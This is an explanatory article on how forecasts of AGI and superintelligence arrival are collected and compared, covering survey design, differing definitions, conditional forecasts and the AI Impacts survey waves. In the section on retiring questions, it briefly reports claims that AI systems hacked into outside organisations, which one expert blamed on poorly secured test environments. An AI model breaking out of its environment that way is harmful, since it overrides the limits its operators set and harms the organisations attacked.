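# Tracking changes in AGI and superintelligence timeline estimates

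## What a timeline estimate is and what tracking one involves

A timeline estimate is a forecast of when a defined milestone in artificial intelligence will arrive. The milestone is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI) or artificial superintelligence (ASI). AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, and ASI is AI that is far better than the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Computer scientists have forecast dates for such milestones since at least the early 1970s. Tracking the estimates means collecting them repeatedly and judging how much weight to give any change.

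Timeline estimates can change a lot between surveys. AI Impacts, a research project that surveys machine-learning researchers, asked when machines will outperform human workers at every task. The median answer was 2061 in 2016 and 2042 in 2024. The nineteen-year difference might come from researchers changing their minds, or from surveying different researchers, since AI Impacts draws a new sample each time. It might also come partly from chance.

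### The curve behind the date

People usually quote a single year, but a full estimate is a curve. Let T be the unknown date of arrival. For every year t, the curve gives the probability that the milestone has happened by then:

F(t) = P(T ≤ t)

F never falls as t increases, because anything that has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2041. The year in which F reaches 50% is the median date, which is the figure that appears in headlines.

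In a survey run in 2012 and 2013 and reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked experts for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), defined as a machine able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. Read as one curve, these give a 10% chance of arrival by 2022, 40% between 2022 and 2040, another 40% between 2040 and 2075, and 10% for later or never. A straight line between the first two points puts the chance by 2030 at about 28%. The curve climbs fairly steeply from 2022 to 2040 and then flattens into a long tail, because the next 40% is spread over 35 years instead of 18.

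Trackers prefer medians to means because of that tail. Respondents could pick any year from 2012 to 5000, so a few very late answers could raise the mean far more than any early answer could lower it. The mean for the 50% point was 2081, forty-one years later than the median.

Two features of the survey matter when comparing this curve with another. Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that scientific activity would continue without major negative disruption, so the dates leave out the chance that a war or collapse stops research. They also let respondents answer "never", which 4.1% did for the 50% point and 16.5% did for the 90% point. The published medians exclude those answers. Counting "never" as later than any year would either move the 90% date past 2075 or leave it unchanged.

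The same issue arises for a single forecaster. Someone who gives the milestone an 80% chance of ever happening has a curve that levels off at 80%, so it has no 90% point. Their median date is the year in which the curve reaches 50%. Their median assuming the milestone does happen is the year in which the curve reaches 40%, which comes earlier. Both figures are correct, but a tracker who compares one with the other will see an apparent change even though the forecaster's view is the same.

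### Calendar dates and years remaining

Forecasters state an estimate either as a calendar date or as a number of years from now. A median of 2061 given in 2016 is 45 years away, and a median of 2042 given in 2024 is 18 years away. The distance shrank by 27 years, 19 because the estimated date moved earlier and 8 because time passed between the two forecasts.

A forecast can stay the same on one scale while changing on the other. Someone who answers "in 25 years" in both 2000 and 2025 has moved their median date from 2025 to 2050. Someone who answers "2050" both times has kept the same date, but the years remaining have fallen from 50 to 25. Müller and Bostrom warned that AI predictions tend to cluster around 25 years away, whenever one asks. In that pattern, the predicted date moves one year later every year.

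Some surveys ask how many years remain until a milestone. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a survey of attendees at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018. The median answer was 25 years for AI able to do 90% of the tasks people are paid for and 50 years for 99% of them, which correspond to 2043 and 2068. Converting between years remaining and calendar years requires the date of the survey, which can be well before the publication date. The 2040 median from 2012–13 appeared in a 2016 book, and a reader who counts from 2016 will get 24 years when respondents meant 27 or 28.

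### Where the estimates come from

Surveys come in two designs. A repeated cross-section puts the same questions to a newly drawn sample each time, as AI Impacts does. A panel goes back to the same people, so a change in the group's answer reflects changes in its members' answers, provided nobody drops out. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a survey of machine-learning researchers, included a small panel of recontacted respondents whose estimate moved later, from 2062 to 2076, though the difference was not statistically significant.

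An open platform is a website where anyone can post a forecast and revise it at any time, and the site combines the forecasts. Metaculus is the best known for AI questions. Its median forecast for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the policy research organisation RAND. Language models drafted most of the review's text, and its human authors checked it. Metaculus's questions set a lower bar for AGI than many definitions do, so its dates should be earlier than a survey's even if everybody agreed about the technology.

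Other sources start from the AI systems themselves. A capability measurement records what these systems can do. The research organisation METR, for example, measures tasks by how long they take skilled humans, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. It found that this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. To get an arrival date from these measurements, someone has to extrapolate the trend and decide what task length would count as AGI. In a technical review, such as the *International AI Safety Report*, experts assess the evidence and publish their joint conclusions. A published model calculates a probability distribution over arrival dates from explicit assumptions. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "Biological Anchors" model, for example, compared the computing power available for training AI with estimates of what the human brain uses, and produced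 a median of around 2050.

Timeline estimates also come from individual statements in interviews, essays and company announcements. By 2018, AI Impacts knew of about 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI, of very mixed quality. Such statements appear quickly, but the people who make them choose when to speak. Katja Grace of AI Impacts notes in *Michie and overoptimism* (2015) that public statements tend to be more optimistic than survey answers.

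### How tracking began

Grace's title refers to Donald Michie, who directed machine-intelligence research at Edinburgh University and ran the earliest known poll on the subject. In June 1972 he brought a group of researchers, with one banker as a lay assessor, to Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como to discuss the social implications of their work. Drawing on the meeting's archives, Powell (2023) reports in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* that Michie gave participants two copies of a questionnaire, one for the first day and one for the last. This made the poll a panel survey with two waves a few days apart.

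Michie then put the same questions to sixty-seven British and American computer scientists and published the results in 1973. One question asked how many years it would take for a computing system to show intelligence at adult human level. Nobody chose 5 years, one person chose 10, seventeen chose 20, nineteen chose 50 and twenty-five chose more than 50. The median answer was 50 years, or 2022. Müller and Bostrom reprint these figures as percentages, but they are almost certainly numbers of people, because they add up to 62 and Grace counts sixty-three respondents.

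This poll does not support early AI researchers' reputation for wild optimism. Grace points out that its median of fifty years is longer than the thirty to forty that most later surveys had given by 2015. She also notes that the scale was coarse. A respondent who thought thirty-five years had to choose between 20 and 50, and may have rounded up. But the median would fall to thirty-five only if about fourteen of the nineteen who chose 50 had meant thirty-five.

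Later accounts disagree about whom Michie surveyed. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the respondents as participants in a lecture series at University College London, which does not match Michie's own description. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* leaves it unclear whether he ran the poll himself, though Powell's archival work largely removes that doubt. Repeating a survey properly requires knowing how the first sample was assembled, and most of that information is missing for Michie's survey, the oldest data point in the field.

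Grace knew of no other survey on human-level AI for the next three decades, after which came a handful of small ones. At a Dartmouth College conference in 2006, 41% of those voting thought machines would take more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would. Twenty-one participants at an AGI conference in 2009 gave median dates from 2030 to 2045, depending on the test the machine had to pass. Anders Sandberg and Bostrom surveyed thirty-five people at a 2011 conference, using nearly the same wording as Müller and Bostrom did a year later. *Sandberg, A. and Bostrom, N. (2011): Machine Intelligence Survey*, an online summary, gives the respondents' dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level AI as 2028, 2050 and 2150.

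Müller and Bostrom wanted to question a larger and more varied group of experts than earlier surveys had. They also wanted to see whether answers change over time, so they kept their questions similar to the earlier ones and proposed that someone repeat the survey later. They wrote to four groups of experts.

| Group | Replies | 10% | 50% | 90% | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI |
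|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and Theory of AI conference | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 60% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 90% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 55% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 50% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 75% |

The last column covers a separate question, which asked respondents to suppose that HLMI already existed and estimate how soon machine intelligence that greatly surpasses every human in most professions would follow. The median chance was 10% within two years and 75% within thirty. Combined with a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040, the 75% figure implies at least a 37.5% chance of superintelligence by 2070. The total would be higher because HLMI could arrive after 2040 and the next step could follow quickly, but the survey data don't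 show by how much. Adding thirty years to 2040 therefore doesn't give a reliable date for superintelligence.

### Stability, sampling and timing

The median estimate moved from 2050 in the 2011 survey to 2040 in the 2012–13 survey, less than two years later, but most of that change seems to come from who replied. As the table shows, 72 of the 170 replies came from people at the AGI conferences, who had committed themselves to general AI as a research goal and gave the earliest median. The other three groups had medians between 2048 and 2050, so without the AGI group the pooled median would also fall in that range, at most two years earlier than the 2011 median.

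This kind of sampling bias is common in the early surveys. According to AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys*, at least two surveys recruited partly from conference sessions on the impacts of AGI, which attract people who already think the subject worth their time. Refusals can also bias a sample. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at one of the conferences, told Müller and Bostrom that "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." To find out whether sceptics were staying away, they then pressed 28 people who had not replied. Three answered, which was too few to tell.

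A second recurring problem is that the same person might not give the same answer twice, even if nothing had happened in between. Few people have settled probabilities in mind for a year like 2075, and many may make them up when asked. If answers are unstable, part of any shift between two survey waves is random variation. The fourteen-year shift in the small recontacted group would look like a serious change of outlook on a chart, but it could be due to chance.

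The remaining problem is how often to update. Sarma and colleagues argue that yearly assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s. The *International AI Safety Report* already supports their argument, since its first edition came out in January 2025 and needed two updates before the end of November. If answers fluctuate, however, a monthly poll gives researchers twelve chances a year to mistake a fluctuation for a trend.

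### Who uses the results

Grant-makers were early users of timeline estimates. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, reviewed the surveys and judged many of the samples weak because they had too few AI scientists or were full of enthusiasts for human-level AI. Governments use timelines to decide how soon to have contingency plans and safety rules in place, company leaders use them to plan research, and investors use them to allocate capital. The estimates seem to affect what people recommend. In wargames that RAND ran in 2024, participants' policy advice varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much lead time they thought they had.

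How closely a user needs to follow the dates depends on the decision. Sarma and colleagues recommend investing in innovation whatever the timeline, and adjusting workforce policy as job losses and productivity changes appear. For longer-range planning, they suggest setting triggers in advance. For example, planners should revisit any assumption that AGI is far off once AI systems can complete multiweek software projects on their own. They also argue that it makes little operational difference whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2030, and that decision-makers should attend to the general shift towards earlier dates. That seems right for a ministry deciding whether to prepare at all, but for a legislature whose new rules take two years to come into force, those three years could determine whether the rules arrive in time.

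## Defining the event whose date is forecast

Two median dates are comparable only if both refer to the same event. Forecasters use "AGI" for several different thresholds and have used "HLMI" for at least two, so forecasts with the same label may refer to different events. The definitions differ mainly in whether the AI has to do physical work, how much it may cost and how well it has to perform.

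### The definitions in use

The AI Impacts surveys use two definitions, given in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025), which reports on the 2022 and 2023 surveys. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour (FAOL) arrives when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions include manual work, exclude cases where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and come with the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." A single task or occupation in which people remain better or cheaper delays the date.

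In Müller and Bostrom's survey, HLMI only had to match a typical human in most professions, with no limit on cost. They later thought they should have explained whether "most professions" meant most kinds of job or the jobs that most people do. If a chart combined the two surveys under one label, the median HLMI date would move from 2040 in 2012–13 to 2061 in 2016, but some of that 21-year difference may be due to the 2016 survey's stricter definition.

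The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) leaves physical work out of its definition of AGI. The institute runs a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments). To count as AGI, a commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. Running it may cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The system is compared with professionals as they performed in 2025, so the standard doesn't rise as people start working with AI.

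Panellists forecast the year in which more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists, which could be later than the year it first exists. A footnote in the same account gives a different threshold, top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks, so there is some doubt about which threshold the panellists had in mind.

Metaculus uses a list of tests, all of which a single system must pass. For "weakly general AI", the system has to:

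- pass a text-only Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal, meaning that judges can't tell it from a person;
- score at least 90% on a set of common-sense language puzzles;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam;
- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play.

The "first general AI system" has to pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and audio, average 90% on exam questions from many subjects, solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems, and assemble a model car from written instructions.

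The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, forecasts when AI research will reach several stages of automation. An automated coder can replace an AI company's entire coding staff. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) place the Superhuman AI Researcher stage roughly at the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) can automate all white-collar work and is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

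| Milestone | Physical work | Cost | Standard of performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (AI Impacts) | Yes | Below human workers | Better at every task |
| FAOL (AI Impacts) | Yes | Below human workers | Better at every occupation |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | No | Up to five times human labour | Above the 90th percentile on 90% of tasks in each job |
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | No | No limit | Pass marks on four tests |
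| First general AI system (Metaculus) | Yes, a model car | No limit | Pass marks on four harder tests |
| Automated coder | No | No explicit limit | Can replace a company's coders |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | No | No explicit limit | Preferable to the best human researchers |
| TED-AI | No | No explicit limit | Better than top experts at virtually all tasks |

Suppose an AI does every office job better than nearly all professionals but costs three times as much and can't assemble anything. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel should count it as AGI. It would not qualify as high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which requires machines to be cheaper than human workers and to do manual work too, and it would fail Metaculus's test of assembling a model car.

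The definitions are vaguest about reliability. An AI that does a job better than people presumably makes fewer serious errors, but neither the HLMI nor the FAOL definition includes an error rate. The institute's definition allows a system to fall short on a tenth of the tasks in each job, and for a pharmacist that tenth could include checking doses. Metaculus sets exact pass marks, but for tests, and a system can do well on a test and still be unreliable at work.

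### Why full automation of labour gets a later date

In the December 2024 survey, the median date was 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for FAOL, according to Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site. FAOL has had the later date in all four surveys, which is hard to make sense of. If machines do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every occupation made up of those tasks, so FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI.

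| Survey | HLMI median | FAOL median | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date moved one year earlier and the FAOL date moved twenty-eight years later. Whether opinion appeared stable or appeared to shift towards much later dates therefore depended on which of the two someone followed.

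The way AI Impacts processed the answers doesn't explain the gap. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) examined the raw 2023 data and found that, among respondents who gave the number of years until a 50% chance, the median was 20 years for HLMI and 70 for FAOL. Differences between the two groups of respondents are also an unlikely cause, because AI Impacts assigned questions at random.

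One known difference is that AI Impacts told only the HLMI group to assume that science would continue without major negative disruption, so FAOL answers can include the chance of such a disruption. The median answers were a 30% chance of HLMI within twenty years and a 2% chance of FAOL. For disruption alone to explain this gap, it would have to prevent about fourteen out of every fifteen arrivals. This calculation is rough because it compares medians from separate groups, but it suggests that the condition explains only a small part of the gap.

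Question order could also have affected the answers. Before estimating a date for FAOL, respondents estimated when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and they named a job likely to be among the last automated. Thinking about specific jobs may have reminded them of difficulties that the phrase "every task" doesn't bring to mind.

In the preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) add, based on their experience of testing the questions, that respondents may have misread them by associating occupations, but not tasks, with physical work. Other answers in the survey give this little support. Respondents most often named jobs in computing and mathematics as the last to be automated (91 answers), followed by jobs in science (77). They also gave even odds that AI would be able to wire a new house within 17 years, a shorter time than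 they gave for HLMI.

Respondents may also have misread the question by answering about adoption, despite the instruction to ignore it. Sarma and colleagues make this mistake in their review, which describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. If people reviewing the field can misread the definition, survey respondents probably can too.

The pattern of answers is consistent with a mix of interpretations. Adamczewski found that respondents' estimates of the chance of FAOL by 2080 or 2100 formed two large clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%, while the HLMI answers had no such split. But real disagreement about the technology could produce the same clusters. Because the two questions differ in wording, conditions and order, the results can't show how much each difference contributes to the gap between the answers. Grace and her colleagues write that they do not know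 what accounts for the gap, and Portfolio reports that the reason was still unclear after the 2024 survey.

Adamczewski treats HLMI and FAOL as two versions of one question and pools the answers. Together with his other changes of method, this gives a median of 2073 for the 2023 survey. He argues that without pooling, readers will choose the date that suits them. Of the seven articles he found that reported either result, six gave only HLMI, which has the earlier date, one gave both, and none gave only FAOL. His worry is justified, but a pooled date matches neither group's answers, and when it moves, readers can't tell from it which answers changed. For tracking, it is better to keep the two series separate and always publish them together.

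### Conditions attached to a forecast

A forecast made on the assumption that science continues undisrupted is a conditional forecast. It gives the probability of arrival if the condition holds, which can be much higher than the overall probability. If C is the condition, the overall probability of arrival by year t is:

F(t) = P(C) × F(t | C) + P(not C) × F(t | not C)

A forecaster might give AGI a 60% chance of arriving by some year if nobody deliberately slows AI development, and a 10% chance if somebody does. With a 30% chance of a slowdown, the overall probability is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%. If the forecaster later raises the chance of a slowdown to 60%, the overall probability falls to 30%. The forecast that assumes no slowdown is still 60%, so a chart of that forecast would show no change.

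This difference became important in 2026. In September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models, and the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on AI companies to slow development. Events like these make further slowdowns seem more likely, which should push overall forecast dates later, but not those that assume no slowdown.

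Two months later, Lifland and colleagues forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". In the same post, they called for pausing or substantially slowing frontier development. If AI companies followed that advice, the forecast's condition would not be met, so the forecast would not be wrong even if no such system appeared in 2027.

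In the AI Impacts survey, it is unclear whether respondents to the HLMI question should allow for a pause in AI development. The question has respondents assume no "major negative disruption" to scientific activity. A war would clearly count, but a respondent who thinks a safety pause would be good for the world may not call it negative. Two people with identical expectations could therefore give different dates if only one of them allows for a pause. The FAOL question has no such condition, so a respondent who follows its wording should allow for pauses of every kind.

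A forecast date can also be conditional on the event happening. The Forecasting Research Institute's panellists gave an 80% chance that a majority of them would agree AGI exists before 2100. Assuming this happens, the median expert date was 2050, with a 75% chance by 2065. The overall median is the year in which the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, because 80% of 62.5% is 50%. Linear interpolation between 2050 and 2065 gives about 2057 or 2058, seven or eight years after the published median.

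### Two ways to date superintelligence

Surveyors can ask when artificial superintelligence will arrive, or how long after AGI it will arrive. AI Impacts takes the second approach, asking respondents to suppose that HLMI exists and to estimate the chance that AI vastly better than humans at all professions will follow. In 2023 the median answers were 10% within two years and 60% within thirty. The thirty-year figure had been 50% in 2016. Müller and Bostrom's thirty-year figure was 75%, but it referred to surpassing people in most professions, so the easier target may explain part of the difference.

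Asking directly when superintelligence will arrive produces a date that needs no further calculation, but that date combines two opinions. If someone's date moves from 2060 to 2050, they may expect AGI sooner or faster progress once it arrives. Asking about the gap between AGI and superintelligence separates the two opinions, but someone then has to combine the gap with the AGI date, and adding the medians gives the wrong answer.

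Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI will arrive in 4 years (60%) or 20 years (40%), and superintelligence will follow 1 year (60%) or 15 years (40%) later. If the gap doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, there are four possible outcomes.

| Years to AGI | Further gap | Years to superintelligence | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 36% | 36% |
| 4 | 15 | 19 | 24% | 60% |
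| 20 | 1 | 21 | 24% | 84% |
| 20 | 15 | 35 | 16% | 100% |

The median time to superintelligence is 19 years, although the median time to AGI (4 years) and the median gap (1 year) add up to only 5. Superintelligence arrives within 5 years only if both steps are fast, and the chance of that is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. The cumulative probability first passes 50% at 19 years. Means, unlike medians, can be added, so a mean time to AGI of 10.4 years and a mean gap of 6.6 years give a mean time to superintelligence of 17 years.

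The result also depends on the two steps being independent. If early AGI always came with a short gap, there would be a 60% chance of superintelligence in 5 years and a 40% chance in 35, so the median would be 5 after all. Such a link is plausible, since conditions that produce AGI quickly, such as abundant computing power, could also speed up the step to superintelligence. Survey designers can find out whether respondents expect this link by asking them about the gap twice, once supposing that AGI arrives early and once supposing that it arrives late.

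### When some respondents think it has already happened

Cybernews, a technology news site, polled 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, and 22.3% said that AGI already exists. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian press account, Cybernews defined AGI as a system able to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't originally trained for. Another 24.3% expected AGI within two years, 19.4% expected it in three to five years, and 3.9% thought it impossible. Cybernews defined superintelligence as AI considerably better than the best human experts across a wide range of intellectual fields, and 5.9% said that it exists.

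Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* (2026), a French account of the same poll, treats the belief that AGI exists as a sign of disagreement over the definition. That seems right, because "a wide range" of tasks is much less than "every task", and Cybernews required neither physical work nor a low price. A researcher could consistently say that AGI exists in this sense and that HLMI is decades away.

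People who think the event has already happened still belong in the sample. An analyst should record their date as "no later than the survey", just as "never" counts as later than any year. The analyst can then calculate the correct median without deciding exactly when AGI arrived.

Leaving out respondents who say AGI already exists would distort the median. The Cybernews percentages correspond to 23 people who said AGI exists, 25 who expected it within two years and 20 who expected it in three to five. If everyone else thought it would take longer or never happen, and answers are spread evenly within each band, the median for all 103 people is about two and a half years away. Without the 23, it is about four and a quarter. The distortion would grow over time as the most bullish respondents became convinced that AGI exists and dropped out of the calculation. The median could then move later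 even while opinion was shifting toward earlier dates.

A survey form needs to let respondents say that the event has already happened. Müller and Bostrom offered years from 2012 onwards, so anyone who thought HLMI already existed could only pick the first year on the list. The organisers of the 2006 Dartmouth conference included "today" as an option when they asked how soon people would understand the brain well enough to simulate human thought, and 5 of 89 voters chose it. It would be useful to ask anyone who gives such an answer which system meets the definition and when it first did so. The replies would show whether respondents were impressed by a new system or were reading the definition loosely.

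### Retiring or replacing a question

Once half of the respondents think the event has happened, the median date is in the past and the question no longer produces a forecast. Survey designers should introduce a successor question earlier, when a sizeable minority thinks the event has happened, so that both questions can run together for a while.

Some questions are unsuitable for forecasting because no observation could settle them. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* (2026) defines the singularity as the point beyond which people can no longer predict or control technological change. Musk pointed to AI systems that had hacked into outside organisations and solved open mathematical problems. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, blamed the hacking on badly secured test environments. Musk and Crowcroft could agree on everything that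 happened and still disagree about whether the singularity had arrived.

Exact tests avoid that problem but go out of date. The Loebner Prize, on which Metaculus modelled one of its tests for weakly general AI, was last held in 2019. Changing such a test partway through would make forecasts from before and after the change not directly comparable. It is better to leave the old question unchanged and open a new one under a different name.

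A tracker who wants to connect the two series can give each wording to a random half of the respondents in the same survey. If the old wording gives 2042 and the new one 2046, the new wording adds four years in that survey. This adjustment may not hold in later surveys. The gap between HLMI and FAOL fell from 104 years in 2022 to 69 in 2023, so using the 2022 gap to convert one into the other in 2023 would have produced an error of 35 years.

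Old questions can still be useful after the event seems to have happened. AI Impacts kept all of its 2016 tasks in the later surveys, whether or not its researchers thought AI could already do them. When respondents give a future date for something AI already does, they either haven't kept up with AI progress or understand the task differently from the people who wrote the question.

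## Repeating a survey of AI researchers

AI Impacts has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times, each time inviting people who had published at leading AI venues the year before and asking them nearly the same questions. The median date forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 19 years earlier over the four surveys. It moved 13 of those years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which were roughly fourteen months apart.

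| Wave | Answers collected | Authors invited | Respondents | HLMI median | FAOL median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3 May to 28 June | NIPS and ICML 2015 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 12 June to 3 August | NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) and ICML 2021, a random half | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 5 to 24 October | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and JMLR 2022 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | December | The same six venues, 2023 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

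*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* by Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) reported the first wave. The 2024 figures come from Portfolio's coverage of the results, which AI Impacts published in September 2026.

Each respondent answers only a random selection of the questions, so each date in the table is based on answers from only some of the respondents. In the 2023 survey, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question and 774 answered the FAOL question. In the 2016 survey, the numbers were 259 and 97.

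Sources disagree about the 2022 HLMI date. AI Impacts first reported 2059, and Portfolio still gives that year. Grace and colleagues explain in their preprint that small changes to their code and better data cleaning later moved the result to 2060, which is the better figure to compare with 2047. This one-year revision is as large as the whole change between the 2016 and 2022 waves, so those waves are best read as showing no movement. Sources also disagree about the 2016 FAOL date. The preprint gives 2138, which matches the original estimate of 122 years, and the later journal article gives 2136.

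### What stayed the same and what changed

According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all of the 2023 questions were identical to those in both earlier waves. For most milestones, the researchers ask half of the respondents how likely the milestone is within 10, 20 and 50 years, but the HLMI question mistakenly uses 40 years instead of 50. Grace and colleagues kept the mistake so that the waves would stay comparable. That was sensible, because correcting it would have changed one of the three points from which they draw each of those respondents' curves. However, the 2017 paper gives the years as 10, 25 and 50. If respondents saw those years in 2016, the wording has changed once.

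The sample changed more than the questions did. In 2022, AI Impacts invited only a random half of the authors, because another survey was using the other half. Inviting a random half makes the results noisier but doesn't favour any type of researcher. In 2023, AI Impacts invited all the authors and added four venues, which could have brought in people with different views.

The population surveyed can change even when the list of venues stays the same. AI Impacts contacted 1,634 authors in 2016. In 2022 it received 738 replies, a response rate of 17%, which implies about 4,300 invitations from a full list of about 8,700 authors. The same two conferences therefore had about five times as many authors as before, many of whom had probably entered the field since 2015.

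In the 2024 wave, AI Impacts also removed people it had invited by mistake, which cut the sample from 2,052 responses to 1,580. Grace and colleagues don't list this exclusion for 2023. If the 2023 sample also included people invited by mistake, removing such people only in 2024 could explain some of the five-year shift between the two surveys. Recalculating the 2023 date under the 2024 rule would show how much.

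### Whether the new venues moved the date

Grace and colleagues checked the effect of the new venues by comparing groups within the 2023 wave. About 58% of participants had published at NeurIPS or ICML and so would have qualified under the old rule. Their opinions were very similar to those of the full sample. The FAOL dates of the old-venue and new-venue groups differed by 6.3 years. Since the new group made up 42% of participants, this difference would move the combined date by only two or three years, much less than the 48 years by which the FAOL date had moved.

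By a rough calculation, the new group could have produced the HLMI shift on its own only if its date was about 31 years earlier than that of NeurIPS and ICML authors. If NeurIPS and ICML authors had stayed at 2060, the other 42% would have needed a date around 2029 to bring the combined date down to 2047. A gap that large would be hard to describe as "very similar opinions".

Asking beyond machine learning also made little difference in an earlier survey, and if anything it gave later dates. In 2017, the computer scientist Toby Walsh asked a broader group of AI and robotics experts an almost identical HLMI question. The median dates were 2061 for AI experts and 2065 for roboticists. Grace and colleagues give 2057 as the corresponding figure for their machine-learning researchers. The 2061 date for that group comes from averaging all the respondents' curves.

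Chance is also an unlikely explanation for the 13-year shift. Grace and colleagues applied Yuen's test, which compares two averages after discarding the most extreme answers at both ends, to respondents who had named a year for each probability. The average wait until a 50% chance of HLMI fell by 12.5 years between 2022 and 2023, with a confidence interval from 7.6 to 17.4. If the test compares years remaining, as it appears to, a little over one year of that fall is the time that passed between the surveys, but the rest is still well above zero.

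So the most likely explanation is that the two groups of respondents really differed in outlook. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two waves, which may have contributed to the difference. But researchers also saw a year of public argument about AI risk and regulation, and the survey didn't include a question about why respondents chose their dates. The data therefore can't separate the effect of the new systems from the effect of the attention they received.

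### Two versions of the same question

AI Impacts asks for dates in two ways and assigns each respondent at random to one of them for the whole survey. For HLMI, the two versions amount to the following:

- **Fixed probabilities:** How many years until there is a 10% chance of HLMI? A 50% chance? A 90% chance?
- **Fixed years:** How likely is HLMI within 10 years? Within 20 years? Within 40 years?

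Both versions ask for points on the same curve, so a perfectly consistent person would produce the same curve either way. In the raw 2023 answers, however, the median respondent to the fixed-probabilities version put a 50% chance of HLMI 20 years away, in 2043, while the median respondent to the fixed-years version gave it a 30% chance by then.

This is a framing effect, a difference in answers caused by how the question is asked. It looks even larger when expressed as dates. When Grace and colleagues averaged the respondents' curves, the 50% point was 17 years away (2040) for the fixed-probabilities group and 34 years away (2057) for the fixed-years group. AI Impacts had assigned researchers to these groups at random.

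The fixed-years version also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022. One possible reason is that the other version asks respondents for a year by which HLMI has a 90% chance of arriving, which largely assumes that it will eventually arrive. Someone who doubts this can say so more easily in the fixed-years version, by giving a low probability for each of the three years. This explanation is only a guess. The 2017 paper notes that earlier forecasting research had found similar differences but had not shown which version is more accurate, so AI Impacts gives the two equal weight.

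The mix has to stay constant from wave to wave, or the date will move when nobody has changed their mind. Suppose that a later survey gave three quarters of its respondents the fixed-probabilities version instead of half. Weighting the two 2023 results directly, the wait would fall from 25.5 years to about 21:

0.5 × 17 + 0.5 × 34 = 25.5

0.75 × 17 + 0.25 × 34 = 21.25

This is an approximation, because the median of a combined curve isn't exactly the average of two medians (the combined 2023 figure was 24 years). But it shows that a different mix could shift the estimate by about four years, nearly as much as the published change from 2023 to 2024. Dropping the fixed-years version would have moved the 2023 date from 2047 to 2040.

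Assigning equal numbers of people to each version doesn't quite guarantee an equal mix of answers. Grace and colleagues remove answers in which the probability of an event falls as time passes, since that is impossible. When someone has made this mistake, Grace and colleagues also remove any of that person's fixed-years answers whose three probabilities add up to 100%, because the person has probably misread the question as asking them to divide 100% between three periods. These rules can remove more answers from one version than from the other. Calculating a date for each version and then averaging the two is safer. Publishing both dates alongside the average would let readers see whether they moved together.

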